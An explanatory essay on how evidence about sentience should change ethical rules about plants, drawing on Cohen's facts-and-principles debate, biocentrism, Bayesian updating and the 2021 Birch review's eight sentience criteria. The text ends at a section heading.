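# Revising Ethical Rules When Evidence About Sentience Changes: The Case of Plants

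## How an ethical rule depends on facts about who can suffer

Many ethical rules about animals, plants and people who cannot speak for themselves depend on a factual claim about which beings can suffer. Examples include rules on boiling live crabs and on giving anaesthetics to newborn babies. For some beings that claim is uncertain. Most scientists and philosophers think that plants feel nothing, but few could say exactly what would prove it. How people should revise a rule in response to evidence about suffering depends partly on what they have reason to believe and partly on what they owe to one another and to other beings.

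Someone who mows lawns, fells trees and eats lettuce without worrying about harming them might justify this by saying that plants cannot suffer. Suppose a series of experiments then makes that less certain. Whether she should stop eating lettuce, eat less of it or carry on as before depends on what her rule about plants was based on.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Some philosophers use the word for felt experience of any kind, and Godfrey-Smith (2023) distinguishes the two senses in *Boundaries of Consideration*. The narrower sense matters here because a creature that saw colours but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant could not suffer. Nociception is the detection of damaging stimuli, and it can occur without felt pain. For example, a person's hand jerks back from a hot pan before they feel pain, so the movement alone does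 not show that they felt any.

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. Sebo contrasts a person with a painting in *Moral Circle Explosion*. We may have a duty not to destroy either, but we have the duty about the painting only for the sake of people who care about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being with standing can itself be wronged.

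A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in plant sentience is 0.02 thinks the odds are 49 to 1 against it.

### Taking the rule apart

The lettuce-eater's reasoning has three parts:

- **Principle:** causing suffering is wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it.
- **Factual premise:** plants cannot suffer.
- **Derived rule:** people may use plants freely and owe the plants nothing.

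(She may still have duties *about* plants. Felling a neighbour's oak wrongs the neighbour, much as wrecking the neighbour's car would.)

If suffering matters and plants cannot suffer, nobody wrongs a plant by making it suffer, but killing it might still wrong it. The conclusion that people may use plants freely also requires the premise that only sentient beings have moral standing. Godfrey-Smith's "Sentience Principle" combines two claims that a person can doubt separately: "All and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration." The "only" claim permits people to eat lettuce today, while the "all" claim would require them to consider its interests if it turned out to be sentient.

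Now suppose the evidence shifts. What happens, in order?

1. The new observation changes her credence in the factual premise. How far depends on the observation. If a plant with no feelings would be just as likely to show the same response, because the response is only nociception, her credence should hardly move. Say that the evidence is better than that, and her credence in plant sentience rises from 0.02 to 0.10.
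2. The principle stays where it was. It contains no reference to plants, and she could have held it before anyone had studied one. If plants do suffer, the principle covers more beings than she thought.
3. The derived rule loses some of its support. It does not flip into its opposite, since at 0.10 plants are still probably not sentient. To say what should replace it, she needs a further rule for acting on probabilities.

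She may also have had another reason for the rule all along. If she believes that people may eat whatever they need to survive, she may still eat lettuce, but a lawn is harder to defend because she doesn't need one to survive.

Something like this has happened with insects. Godfrey-Smith used to wonder whether they might perceive the world without feeling pain from injury. Then in 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reported that bumblebees were less likely to avoid painfully hot feeders when those feeders held a sweeter sugar solution than the cool ones did. The bees seemed to be trading off heat against sweetness, and researchers had treated similar trade-offs in crustaceans as good evidence of pain. Godfrey-Smith says the result is not decisive and warns against extending it to all insects, but he now puts insects among the animals for which "quite a lot can be said on the yes side". This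 evidence concerns whether insects feel pain and has no bearing on whether pain matters.

### Cohen's argument that some principles rest on no facts

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that all fact-based principles have this structure. His article "Facts and Principles" (2003) was an attack on John Rawls, who had held that even the first principles of justice depend on general facts about human life. By a principle Cohen meant a general directive about what to do. By a fact he meant any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out his premises, which come to this:

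1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. That explanation brings in a more ultimate principle, one that a person would go on holding even if she stopped believing the fact.
3. Such explanations cannot go on for ever. Fairly soon they reach a principle that does not depend on any fact.

So anyone who holds a principle because of some fact also holds, at bottom, a principle that no fact supports.

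Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, work through Cohen's own example of promise-keeping. Someone thinks people should keep promises because only then can others safely pursue their projects. That fact counts in favour of keeping promises because people ought to help others pursue their projects, perhaps because people need projects to be happy and their happiness ought to be promoted. Nielsen (2012), in *Rescuing Political Theory from Fact-Insensitivity*, recounts how Cohen takes this chain of reasons further and arrives at the principle that one ought to respect beings with "respect-meriting characteristics". One can accept this principle without believing that such beings exist, because it is about what to do if they do.

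The lettuce-eater faces the same questions. Why does the fact that plants cannot suffer support using them freely? She might reply that only a being that can suffer has a claim on her, a principle she would still hold if she learned that plants do suffer. Why is suffering so important? She might answer that it makes a life go worse for the one living it, but this fact supports her principle only if it matters how lives go for those who live them. It is hard to see what further fact about the world she could offer to support that.

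Cohen thought the chain must end because few people would believe in an infinite nest of principles, and because someone who had to go on giving further principles for ever would not know why she held the ones she did. His conclusion applies to anyone who has a clear grasp of what her principles are and why she holds them. If such a person's rule about plants rests on a fact about suffering, she has a deeper commitment that facts about plants do not support and, on their own, cannot undermine. The conclusion cannot show that suffering matters, because it applies to principles whether they are right or wrong.

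A principle about suffering can hold independently of the facts, even though what it requires depends heavily on who suffers. In his reply to Cohen, Pogge distinguishes principles that refer to facts in their content from principles that apply only if certain facts hold. "If a being can suffer, do not hurt it needlessly" is of the first kind, so new evidence about plants can change what it requires without changing the principle itself.

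### Is the deeper principle empty?

In *How Insensitive*, Kofman (2012) objects that Cohen's result is too easy to get. Anyone can turn a fact-based rule into a fact-free one by moving the fact into an if-clause. "People may use plants freely because plants cannot suffer" becomes "If plants cannot suffer, people may use them freely." The second sentence would hold whatever we discovered about plants, so it passes Cohen's formal test. But it only repeats the link between the fact and the rule, and that link is what needed explaining.

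This is a good objection to some chains of reasoning, but not to this one. Kofman accepts that a deeper principle explains something when it is more general than the rule beneath it, as "waste is wrong" explains "turn off the lights when you leave". The lettuce-eater's principle is general in this way. It applies to stones, dogs, crabs and babies as well as lettuces, so she can check it against cases other than plants, and some of the answers may be unwelcome. That is enough to answer the charge of emptiness. Someone who can offer only the if-sentence about plants is in a worse position, because she has given no reason for her rule and nobody could work out from it what she ought to think about crabs.

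Kofman's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that plausible principles have unstated exceptions. For example, people need not keep a promise that someone extorted from them, or one that would cause serious harm. Every such exception ranks one value above another, and the lettuce-eater's principle leaves many of these rankings unstated in the words "unless there is a good enough reason." As long as only animals suffer, she can avoid deciding whether her dinner is a good enough reason to hurt something, because she can eat lentils instead. If lentils suffer too, she has to decide. The discovery would show how much of her principle she had never worked out, though it would not contradict the principle.

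Ronzoni and Valentini raise a different worry on behalf of Rawls. They accept that the chain ends in a fact-free principle, but suggest that it could be a principle about method, such as not building a moral theory on assumptions beyond what anyone can plausibly claim to know. This matters a good deal for the dispute about justice but less for plants, since experiments on plants do not bear on that principle either.

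### Doubting who is sentient, and doubting whether sentience is what matters

So far the lettuce-eater has been sure that sentience is what counts, but she might not be. Sebo distinguishes empirical uncertainty, about who has the features that give a being moral standing, from moral uncertainty, about which features those are. For example, someone might be 90% confident in a theory of mind on which plants are not sentient and 10% confident in one on which they are. Similarly, someone might be 90% confident in a moral theory that permits a killing and 10% confident in one that forbids it. Sebo thinks it would be wrong in either case to act as though the 10% were zero.

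The moral question divides sentientists from biocentrists. Sentientism is the view that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for moral standing. Delon's *Agential value* gives the core argument for it. Moral standing protects interests, and only a being with a welfare has interests. A being has a welfare only if things can go well or badly from its own point of view, and only sentient beings have a point of view. Delon writes that there is something it is like to be a cat but nothing it is like to be catnip. The view extends beyond utilitarians, who judge acts by the welfare they produce. Godfrey-Smith points out that Christine Korsgaard, who works in the tradition of Kant, and Martha Nussbaum, who starts from the ways animals strive to live, both build their theories around agency and then limit them to sentient animals. Both of their books use plants as a contrasting case.

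Biocentrism is the view that every living being has moral standing, whether or not it is sentient. Sebo cites Kenneth Goodpaster (1978) for a modern defence and gives the reasoning roughly as follows. Biological needs are enough to give a being interests. Consciousness is one of many tools that organisms evolved to meet those needs, and it is unclear why the tool humans happen to have should count for more than the tools plants have. Ronald Sandler defends a related view in *Plant Ethics*, a collection introduced by Kallhoff, Di Paola and Schörgenhumer. He argues that natural selection has organised plants towards ends, and that plants therefore have interests that people ought to care about for the plants' sake.

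The usual objection is that this view gives interests to too many things. Sandler's account implies that bacteria and even artefacts have interests, and he spends part of his chapter answering the charge that this is absurd. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings* argues that a biocentrist should find washing her hands morally troubling, because it kills an enormous number of microbes. That seems too quick, since a biocentrist can say that a microbe counts, but very little. The harder question is whether a need that nobody feels is an interest at all. Tatjana Višak, in the same collection as Sandler, thinks it is not. She argues that plants have no welfare and that all the reasons to protect them come from animals, including humans. Botanists could agree on every fact about how a lettuce grows and still disagree about whether its unfelt needs are interests.

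Evidence of plant sentience would change less for a biocentrist, who already grants plants moral standing. But a biocentrist can also hold that certain rights, such as the right not to suffer unnecessarily, belong only to beings that can suffer. On that view, a plant found to feel pain would gain that right in addition to the moral claims it already had.

A little arithmetic shows how the two kinds of uncertainty combine. Let *s* be a person's credence that plants are sentient and *b* her credence in biocentrism, with the rest of her credence in sentientism. If the two questions are independent, her credence that plants have moral standing should be

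*b* + (1 − *b*) × *s*.

When *s* rises from 0.02 to 0.10, as in the earlier example, a convinced sentientist's (*b* = 0) credence that plants have standing also rises from 0.02 to 0.10. A convinced biocentrist's (*b* = 1) credence stays at 1. Someone who gives biocentrism a credence of 0.2 goes from about 0.22 to 0.28, and most of that 0.28 comes from moral uncertainty about biocentrism, which the experiments did not address. The numbers are invented and leave out how *much* a plant would matter, but they show why two people can agree about what an experiment found and still change their views about plants by very different amounts.

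Sebo thinks that only sentient beings have moral standing and that plants are not sentient. He still gives plants some consideration because he accepts that either view could be wrong, and he concludes that people should aim to harm plants less, other things being equal.

### When evidence counts against the principle

The discussion so far has assumed that evidence cannot undermine the principle itself, but one discovery might. Thompson (2025), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, discusses biopsychism, the position that all organisms feel. If biopsychism is true, then wheat, yeast and bacteria are sentient. Sentientists and biocentrists would then give moral standing to all the same organisms, and sentientists would have to justify killing bacteria when they wash their hands.

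If sentience is everywhere, some people would doubt the Sentience Principle's claim that all sentient beings have moral standing. *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* discusses the even broader view that consciousness exists throughout nature, and quotes a writer who asks what vegetarians would have left to eat. It replies that the ethics depends on which things are conscious, what sort of consciousness each has, and what sort matters for moral status. A person who learns that nearly everything is sentient may become stricter about which sort matters.

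Philosophers usually approach the question of whether she may revise her rule through reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Rawls, in which people adjust their general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Someone might give up a judgement because it conflicts with a principle, or revise a principle because it conflicts with a firm enough judgement. The lettuce-eater used to believe that every sentient being has moral standing, that nobody wrongs wheat by harvesting it, and that wheat is not sentient. If she gives up the last belief, the other two become hard to reconcile. She could decide that harvesting does wrong the wheat, that the wheat has a claim but human hunger outweighs it, or that sentience is not sufficient for moral standing.

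In a 2007 paper that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Peter Carruthers called it a "fixed point" that invertebrates make no direct claims on people. He granted that they have beliefs, desires and simple plans, but said that it is not wrong to ignore their suffering. His rule never assumed that insects cannot suffer, so the bumblebee experiment gives him no reason to change it.

Sebo gives some reason not to rely heavily on the judgement that harvesting wheat is harmless. People tend to overvalue traits that humans have, and past generations wrongly excluded beings more often than they wrongly included them. The judgement is also convenient for people who eat bread. The reasons for thinking that a dog's pain matters are about the dog, so they are no weaker if wheat feels something too. Near-universal sentience therefore looks like a poor reason to deny that suffering counts, and a better reason to ask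 how much each being feels and whether some claims weigh more than others. Shelly Kagan, whose view Sebo describes, argues that the interests of beings with more sentience or agency deserve more consideration.

Nielsen thinks Cohen was wrong from the start. He holds that moral principles belong to a web of beliefs that includes factual ones, and that the "fundamental" principles are just the ones people would give up last. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, makes the similar point that people's most secure moral judgements are about beings like themselves in circumstances like their own. Cohen accepted that principles and judgements can be revised in light of each other, but wanted to keep factual beliefs out of that process.

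The best reply came from Thomas Hurka, who wrote in a comment on Mandle's essay that what explains a truth can differ from the evidence for it. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but people discovered the law of gravity by watching things fall. In the same way, learning that wheat is sentient might lead the lettuce-eater to realise that she never really believed that all sentient beings have standing. The discovery about wheat would be her evidence for the narrower principle, but it would not make that principle true.

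She could have found out earlier by asking herself whether wheat would have a claim on her if it turned out to feel. If the question alone would have changed her mind, a thought experiment could have done everything the real experiment did, as Cohen would expect. But Cohen admitted that thought experiments have limits. He found it "bewildering" to say which principles would suit beings who lived for only twenty-four hours but were otherwise like human adults. Real evidence makes people take a strange case seriously, but it also gives them a motive to choose a convenient answer. If someone said beforehand that wheat would have a claim on her if it could feel, and takes that back when she might have to give up bread, she needs a reason other than wanting to keep eating it.

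## How observations change the probability that a being is sentient

The rise in the lettuce-eater's credence in plant sentience from 0.02 to 0.10 was an assumption. With a real experiment, she would have to work out the size of the change herself, and she could not check whether the plant feels anything, because nobody can directly observe another being's feelings. The best evidence that another adult is in pain is that they say they are, but a plant, a crab or a newborn baby cannot say so.

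Scientists judge whether other mammals are sentient by their likeness to humans. A rat has a neocortex, the layered outer tissue of the brain that scientists link most closely to experience in people, and almost nobody doubts that rats feel. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) describes how this reasoning weakens for animals less closely related to humans. Birds have no neocortex, but they have a structure with similar connections. Fish have nothing that closely resembles a neocortex, and a few scientists still doubt that fish feel pain. Crabs and humans have evolved separately for over 500 million years, so comparing their brains gives little evidence about whether crabs feel. The differences don't show that crabs feel nothing, because very different structures can serve the same function, as the eyes of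 octopuses and mammals do.

Researchers look for markers, which are observable traits or behaviours that they think raise the probability of sentience, but it is hard to say by how much.

### The eight criteria of the 2021 review

The UK government commissioned the 2021 review from a team at the London School of Economics (LSE) under the philosopher Jonathan Birch. It wanted to know whether animal welfare law should cover cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps). The team judged over 300 studies against eight criteria. Four concern the nervous system:

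1. The animal has nociceptors, receptors that respond to damaging stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own body chemicals change its response to injury or threat, in a way that fits their dulling pain.

The other four concern behaviour:

5. The animal trades off a threat against a chance of reward, flexibly enough to suggest that it weighs both on a common scale.
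6. It protects an injured spot flexibly, for example by guarding or rubbing it.
7. It learns to associate a damaging stimulus with a neutral one, or learns new ways of avoiding harm.
8. When injured, it shows that it values painkillers, for example by learning to dose itself or by putting the drug ahead of food.

These criteria revise a list that Smith and Boyd published in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. The older list required opioid receptors, although an invertebrate might regulate pain with some other chemical. Some of its criteria were also too easy to satisfy, since a reflex could count as a response like a human's. Sea anemones, for example, become more sensitive to a stimulus they have encountered before, even though they have no central nervous system. Birch and colleagues wanted behaviour that needs central processing. By their account, laboratory rats meet all eight criteria, and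 jellyfish and sea anemones convincingly meet none.

The team rated their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, from "no confidence" to "very high". High confidence means the evidence convinced them, though some reasonable doubt remained. Low confidence means the evidence is thin or poor, not that there is evidence the animal lacks the trait. They then counted the criteria that each group met with high or very high confidence.

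| Criteria met | Grade of evidence for sentience | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong | Octopuses (7) |
| 5–6 | Strong | True crabs (5) |
| 3–4 | Substantial | Squid and cuttlefish (4 each); hermit crabs and their relatives (3); lobsters and crayfish (3) |
| 2 | Some | Spiny lobsters; caridean shrimps |
| 0–1 | Sentience unknown or unlikely | Nautiluses (1); penaeid shrimps (1) |

The grade describes the strength of the evidence, so meeting five of the eight criteria does not mean that a true crab feels five-eighths as much as a rat. *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?* (2022) argues that the longer lists of criteria should lead people to see sentience as having many dimensions. That may well be right, but someone could accept it and still be unsure whether a crab feels anything.

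Birch and colleagues call the scheme a rule of thumb. They say an injured animal seeking out painkillers is compelling evidence by itself, while nociceptors could only ever be a small part of the case. But they declined to give the criteria numerical weights, because the numbers would be somewhat arbitrary. One of the team explained in LSE's *Invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (2023) that they count indicators because the more researchers find, the higher the probability of sentience. Converting the count into a probability takes some arithmetic.

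### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells a person how to revise a credence after an observation. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where "prior" means before the observation and "posterior" means after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the being is sentient, divided by how probable it is if the being is not.

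Suppose the lettuce-eater has a credence of 0.10 that a certain plant is sentient. An experimenter then finds a marker in it that a sentient plant would show with probability 0.6 and a non-sentient plant with probability 0.2.

1. Her prior odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9.
2. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.
3. Her posterior odds are 1/9 × 3 = 1/3.
4. Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 0.25.

Suppose a researcher gives each of 1,000 species a 10% chance of being sentient, so she expects 100 of them to be sentient. If 60 of those 100 show a particular marker, and 180 of the other 900 show it too, then 240 species have the marker and a quarter of them are sentient. The marker is three times as common among sentient species, but most species that show it are not sentient, because non-sentient species far outnumber sentient ones.

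A person's credence after an experiment depends heavily on her credence before it. The same experiment would raise one person's credence from 0.02 to about 0.06 and another's from 0.50 to 0.75, though both agree about what the experimenter found. Raising a credence from 0.02 to 0.10 in one step would require a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. A ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged.

The 2021 grades include neither a prior nor likelihood ratios. If an animal starts with a 0.10 probability of sentience and meets five independent criteria, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the ratios multiply to 243 and the probability rises to 0.96. If each ratio is only 1.5, they multiply to about 7.6 and the probability rises to 0.46. The review's grade would be "strong evidence" in both cases. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025)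 warn against misreading that phrase, pointing out that nobody who defends the criteria has claimed that meeting five of them lifts the probability above 0.5 or any other particular value.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the markers are independent both among sentient beings and among non-sentient beings. Within each group, beings with one marker must be as likely to have the other as beings without it.

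Suppose the experimenter finds another marker in the plant at 0.25, again with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. If the two markers are independent, the odds go from 1/3 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.50. But if a single electrical signal makes the plant both fold its leaves and release a chemical, anyone who has seen the leaves fold should already expect the chemical, whether or not the plant feels anything. The likelihood ratio for the chemical, *given the folding*, is then 1, and the probability stays at 0.25.

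Often the link between the folding and the chemical is weaker. If the folding makes the chemical 90% likely in a sentient plant and 75% likely in one without feelings, finding the chemical multiplies the odds of sentience by 1.2, and the probability rises slightly, to about 0.29.

Irvine (2022), in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, finds a lot of overlap among the eight criteria. An animal whose nociceptors connect to integrative brain regions must have both nociceptors and such regions, so finding that connection satisfies three criteria. Animals with nociceptors also seem always to have a chemical system that dampens them, and drugs similar to those chemicals may well affect that system. So a response to painkillers is roughly what one would expect from nociception alone. Experimenters test whether an animal values painkillers by seeing what it learns or gives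 up, which repeats the criteria on learning and trade-offs.

Lobsters, for example, earn "substantial evidence" by meeting exactly three criteria with high or very high confidence: nociceptors, integrative brain regions and a response to painkillers. If the painkiller result is mostly what we would expect from an animal with nociceptors, lobsters have something closer to two findings than three, and none of the criteria they meet is behavioural. The evidence would then be weaker than three independent findings. That is hardly a reason to think that lobsters feel nothing, since few people have run the behavioural tests on them and the evidence from crabs is also relevant.

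Irvine suggests that researchers prioritise trade-offs, because a convincing one is also indirect evidence of nociceptors, integrative regions and the connections between them. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) reply to their commentators in *Animal sentience research* that a framework for judging existing evidence is different from an agenda for future research. That is a fair answer to advice about what to study next, but the overlap between these kinds of evidence is still a problem, because double-counting also distorts judgements about existing evidence.

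### Where the likelihoods come from

The likelihoods 0.6 and 0.2 are invented. The makers of a pregnancy test can measure real likelihoods by trying it on women and waiting to see who was pregnant. No later observation will confirm whether a crab or a plant is sentient, so people have to get those likelihoods some other way.

One way to judge how strongly a behavior indicates sentience is to compare what people can do with and without awareness. People form some simple associations unconsciously, so similar learning in a snail is weak evidence that it is sentient. Other tasks seem to require awareness. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, cites work by Lina Skora and colleagues that tentatively suggests people cannot learn to respond differently to different visual cues unless they consciously see them. An animal's success at an equally demanding task would therefore warrant a higher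 likelihood ratio.

This works fairly well for vision but badly for pain. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, say it is unclear whether anyone has investigated if people can make trade-offs just as well without conscious feeling. Researchers have no reliable way to separate conscious from unconscious feelings, and some doubt that unconscious ones exist. So the human result needed to set the denominator of the ratio for trade-offs is missing.

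The top half is also in some doubt, because pain may make sentient animals worse at weighing options. Pain and pleasure are usually thought to serve as a common currency for comparing very different goods and harms. But Brown and Birch cite experiments in which pain made people worse at telling high tones from low ones, and others in which people in pain put too much weight on ending it immediately. They reply that pain may disrupt careful deliberation and still drive an older, faster way of choosing, which could be the only one a crab has. That seems plausible, but it is a hypothesis about crabs that would need testing.

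People's theories of consciousness also affect how likely they think an observation would be if an animal were or weren't sentient. One family of theories holds that experience depends on a brain system that models the animal's body, its needs and the space around it. Someone who accepts this will treat goldfish remembering which part of a tank gave them shocks as evidence of sentience. Someone who thinks that experience requires a neocortex will disagree, because on that theory a fish without feelings would remember it too. More goldfish experiments of the same type won't resolve their disagreement, because they assign different likelihoods to the same observation.

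Beings that most people think feel nothing can also help us estimate how often a marker occurs without sentience. Fischer and colleagues discuss spinal cords cut off from brains, plants and protozoa, unconscious humans, and "decerebrate" animals, whose upper brains surgeons have removed or disconnected. Decerebrate rats protect their injuries flexibly, decerebrate cats form basic associations, and unconscious humans have nociceptors connected to integrative brain regions. If these beings really feel nothing, then a being can meet several of the eight criteria without feeling anything.

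Plants are on that list of comparison cases, which is reasonable enough if the question is whether lobsters feel. But using plants this way would be circular for the lettuce-eater, because her question is whether plants feel. If she assumed that they feel nothing and so discounted every marker of sentience they show, no observation of a plant could change her mind. She needs comparison cases whose lack of feeling she doubts less, such as the severed spinal cord.

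Likelihoods measured in animals that can feel can't safely be used to judge whether another kind of animal can feel at all. For example, laboratories score a rat's pain from the shape of its eyes, nose and whiskers. Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, accepts that such a scale probably tracks pain in rats well. But it separates rats that are in pain from rats that aren't, and all of them can feel. To judge whether a crab can feel, we would need to know how often a creature with no feelings would make the same expression. That may be quite often, since the rat's expression is reflex-like.

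Anyone who uses Bayes' rule should therefore work with a range of likelihood ratios. If the numerator stays at 0.6 and the denominator varies from 0.1 to 0.5, the ratio falls from 6 to 1.2. With a prior of 0.10, the posterior probability then falls from 0.40 to 0.12. The rule can't narrow that range, but it shows which number people disagree about.

### The hermit crab and the nematode

Sometimes the bottom figure changes because somebody discovers how an animal produces the behaviour. Birch's main example contrasts hermit crabs with a worm.

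Hermit crabs live in empty shells and are choosy about them. Robert Elwood and colleagues gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Stronger shocks drove more crabs out, but it took a higher voltage to drive out a crab that had a better shell or could smell a predator. For a day afterwards, shocked crabs were more likely to inspect other shells and move into them.

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Experimenters put a harmful barrier of copper ions or concentrated fructose between the worm and a smell that usually means food. Worms are more likely to cross when the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or they are hungry. Described at this level, the worm's behavior is the same as the crab's.

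Birch thinks the resemblance is superficial. The crab has to represent at least one of the things it weighs, the quality of its shell, because it can't sense that quality in the moment as it senses a shock. As the worm gets hungrier, hunger directly reduces its sensitivity to the threat, and nothing in the process needs to represent food and danger and compare them. According to Brown and Birch, one pair of neurons detects the fructose and another detects the smell, and their signals for reversing or going forward simply add up further along the circuit, in some cases with only three neurons involved. In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop strengthens the alarm signal, and hunger weakens that loop.

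With the earlier figures, before anyone had traced the circuit, a person might have given the worm's behaviour a likelihood ratio of 3 and raised her probability that the worm is sentient from 0.10 to 0.25. Once she knows that the circuit would send a hungry worm over the barrier whether or not the worm felt anything, the ratio falls to about 1, and she should return to 0.10. She has no reason to go lower, since a simple explanation of one behaviour leaves open whether the worm feels something else. Birch does not rule out sentience in nematodes and wants more research on them.

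A marker can still be evidence of sentience after scientists find its mechanism, because human wincing has a mechanism too. The evidence weakens when the mechanism resembles one that runs in people without any feeling, such as a reflex. Brown and Birch list seven ways an animal might produce a trade-off. Four involve sentience, such as feeling two things at once and following the stronger feeling. The three that don't are suppression like the worm's, habits trained by an unconscious reward signal, and fixed rules built in by evolution. Some parasitic wasps, for example, seem to decide when to stop laying eggs in a patch by a rule based on how many hosts they have met there.

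Experiments can help to tell these apart. In Gibbons's experiment, bumblebees chose between hot and cool feeders before landing, so they must have been using memory. A follow-up with ten bees found the same pattern when the feeders were empty. Brown and Birch suggest a further test: if present pain holds attention more than remembered pain, a bee already standing on the hot surface should need more sugar to accept the heat than one choosing from a distance. For now, they rate the trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees as some evidence of sentience, though far from conclusive, and find none of the relevant features in the nematode's trade-offs.

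The crab's advantage over the worm is less secure than it looks. Researchers have mapped the worm's whole nervous system but not a hermit crab's, and a similar map might lower the probability that the crab is sentient. Irvine also reports a problem with the shell experiments. Magee and Elwood suggested in 2016 that crabs in the poorer shells may have received effectively stronger shocks because of where the wires sat. They ran a new version with identical shells and different smells, and the crabs that smelled predators were again less likely to leave.

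Irvine reasons about the nematode in the opposite direction to Birch. She assumes that the worm feels nothing and uses it to test the markers, so any criterion it meets must be invalid as it stands. Trade-offs and sensitivity to morphine fail this test. Long-term avoidance also fails, since worms that encounter a smell together with acid will avoid the smell for up to 24 hours, in a life of two or three weeks. In her 2022 commentary she counts the worm as meeting three of the eight criteria, which would give it the same grade as a lobster. Birch disputes the count because he is sceptical that the worm meets any criterion beyond nociception. He also doesn't think there is any animal that it would be absurd to regard as sentient.

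Irvine admits that her assumption may beg the question. For plants it certainly would, which is a good reason to prefer Birch's method of examining the mechanism behind a behavior. But his method requires a diagram of the animal's neural circuits, while hers can be used when nobody knows them. For crabs, the two methods reach similar conclusions. Irvine is persuaded by how a hermit crab inspects a new shell. It looks at the shell, feels the outside and inside with its legs and claws, and remembers what it has learned for up to 40 minutes. She thinks choices that combine this much information are well beyond what the worm's neural circuits can do.

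### Defending and amending the criteria

Fischer and colleagues defend the 2021 criteria with a historical comparison. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals, including birds, though not birds in research or farming. Fischer's team used the 2021 scheme to grade what scientists had published about birds by 1969, most of it on pigeons. Birds would have met three of the eight criteria. Nobody had yet tested whether birds make trade-offs, protect injuries flexibly or value painkillers. If it was right to protect birds on the basis of three criteria, they argue, a standard of five is demanding enough, and flies and cockroaches now meet six.

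One objection is that people in 1970 may have been right to protect birds because they already had a high prior that birds feel, so the published studies hardly mattered. Fischer and colleagues reply that it was far more reasonable then to think of birds as automata, because behaviourism was still influential in psychology and many people thought that consciousness required language or a neocortex. This shows that some scientists had low priors, but it is less clear that legislators or bird owners did. Hindsight may also bias our judgement of the 1970 decision, because it is hard to set aside everything people have learned about birds since. The argument still counts against someone who demands much better evidence for insects than they would have demanded for birds *from the same prior*, but it leaves open how much evidence should trigger legal protection.

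Their amendments are meant to reduce false positives without missing many sentient animals. They would separate criteria that nobody has tested from criteria that an animal has been shown to fail, which score the same in the 2021 count. They would also weight the criteria differently. An animal might earn two points for valuing painkillers and one for associative learning, with a quarter of the points given for weak evidence and all of them for robust evidence.

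Birch and colleagues avoided weighting the criteria because they considered weights arbitrary, but counting every criterion once is also a choice of weights. Adding points also resembles applying Bayes' rule, because multiplying likelihood ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. If one point stands for a ratio of 3, two points stand for a ratio of 9. The totals are still wrong when criteria overlap, and Fischer and colleagues want the scoring to allow for that. They see an advantage in explicit numbers because people can change one and see whether the verdict changes. For example, if a response to painkillers earns no credit in an animal that already has nociceptors, lobsters drop from three criteria to two, and from "substantial" to "some" evidence.

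The last amendment concerns evolutionary relationships. Reviewers have usually pooled the evidence for a whole order of insects and applied the result to every species in it, which can understate the evidence for some species and overstate it for others. Nobody has studied nociceptors in fleas, but fleas very probably have them, because they are close relatives of flies and every insect that scientists have examined has at least some of the genes for detecting damage. In the order that contains bees and wasps, most of the data come from fairly large, social species, while most of the members are tiny, solitary, parasitic wasps. If a bumblebee accepts heat to get sugar, that is good evidence about other bumblebees but much weaker evidence about those wasps.

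## When finding no evidence counts as evidence of absence

People who dismiss the idea of plant suffering often say that there is no evidence for it. Logic textbooks treat it as a fallacy, called an argument from ignorance, to conclude that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. It is just as bad to conclude that lettuces feel something because nobody has shown that they feel nothing. Yet people often reason well from missing evidence. Someone who opens the fridge and sees no milk can conclude that there isn't any. She couldn't conclude this if the door were shut or it were too dark to see inside.

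"There is no evidence that this being is sentient" can likewise describe three situations:

- Nobody has looked.
- Somebody ran a test that would have missed sentience anyway.
- Somebody ran a sensitive test, one that a sentient being would probably have passed, and the being failed it.

Evidence in this field is often thin for practical reasons. Brown (2017), in *Not statistically significant, but still scientific*, notes that researchers often have only a few captive animals, many of them already used to people or trained for other studies. The best tests, such as letting an injured animal dose itself with painkillers, are physically and mentally demanding, and researchers can't always adapt those demands to a new species. These obstacles exist whether or not the animal feels anything, so a shortage of studies is not in itself a reason to think it doesn't.

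Even casual observation can provide evidence of absence. Gardeners have watched plants for thousands of years, and somebody would have noticed if roses cried out when pruned. Nobody has, which is evidence against plants suffering in the way dogs do, but much weaker evidence against feelings that would show only in a plant's chemistry or in growth too slow for anyone to see.

### Sober's analysis and the fishing net

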